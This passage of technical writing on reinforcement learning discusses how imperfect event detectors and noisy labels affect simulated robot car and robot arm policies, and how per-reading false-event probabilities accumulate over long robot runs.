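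The tests of event recognition described here used single agents. In one, Li and colleagues trained a simulated robot car to touch a pillar of a named colour and then enter a portal. All three methods of tracking the machine's state led to effective policies, although naive tracking and independent updating predicted the state poorly when the car moved at random. The detectors were least certain when the car was at the edge of a pillar's range, and the researchers think the trained car avoided this by driving closer. Agents can therefore sometimes compensate for a weak detector, provided the reward gives them a reason to.

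The damage from wrong labels also depends on the learning algorithm. In the task of closing and locking a drawer and a window, Parac, Ardon and colleagues raised a simulated robot arm's success rate from 53% to 92% by switching algorithms while keeping the same imperfect labels. On the two tasks that involved putting a cube in the drawer, the same switch lowered the success rate from 87% to 61% and from 73% to 47%. A result from one algorithm is therefore weak evidence of how well a detector would work for a team trained with another.

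Physical robots also take many more steps than agents on a grid. A robot that reads its sensors ten times per second takes 500 steps in 50 seconds. If it added a 0.02% probability of a false event at every reading, as in the coffee example, after an hour it would be more than 99.9% certain that the event had happened. To prevent this, the designer would have to model how successive readings depend on each other, because a robot that stands still for an hour learns almost nothing new from its camera.
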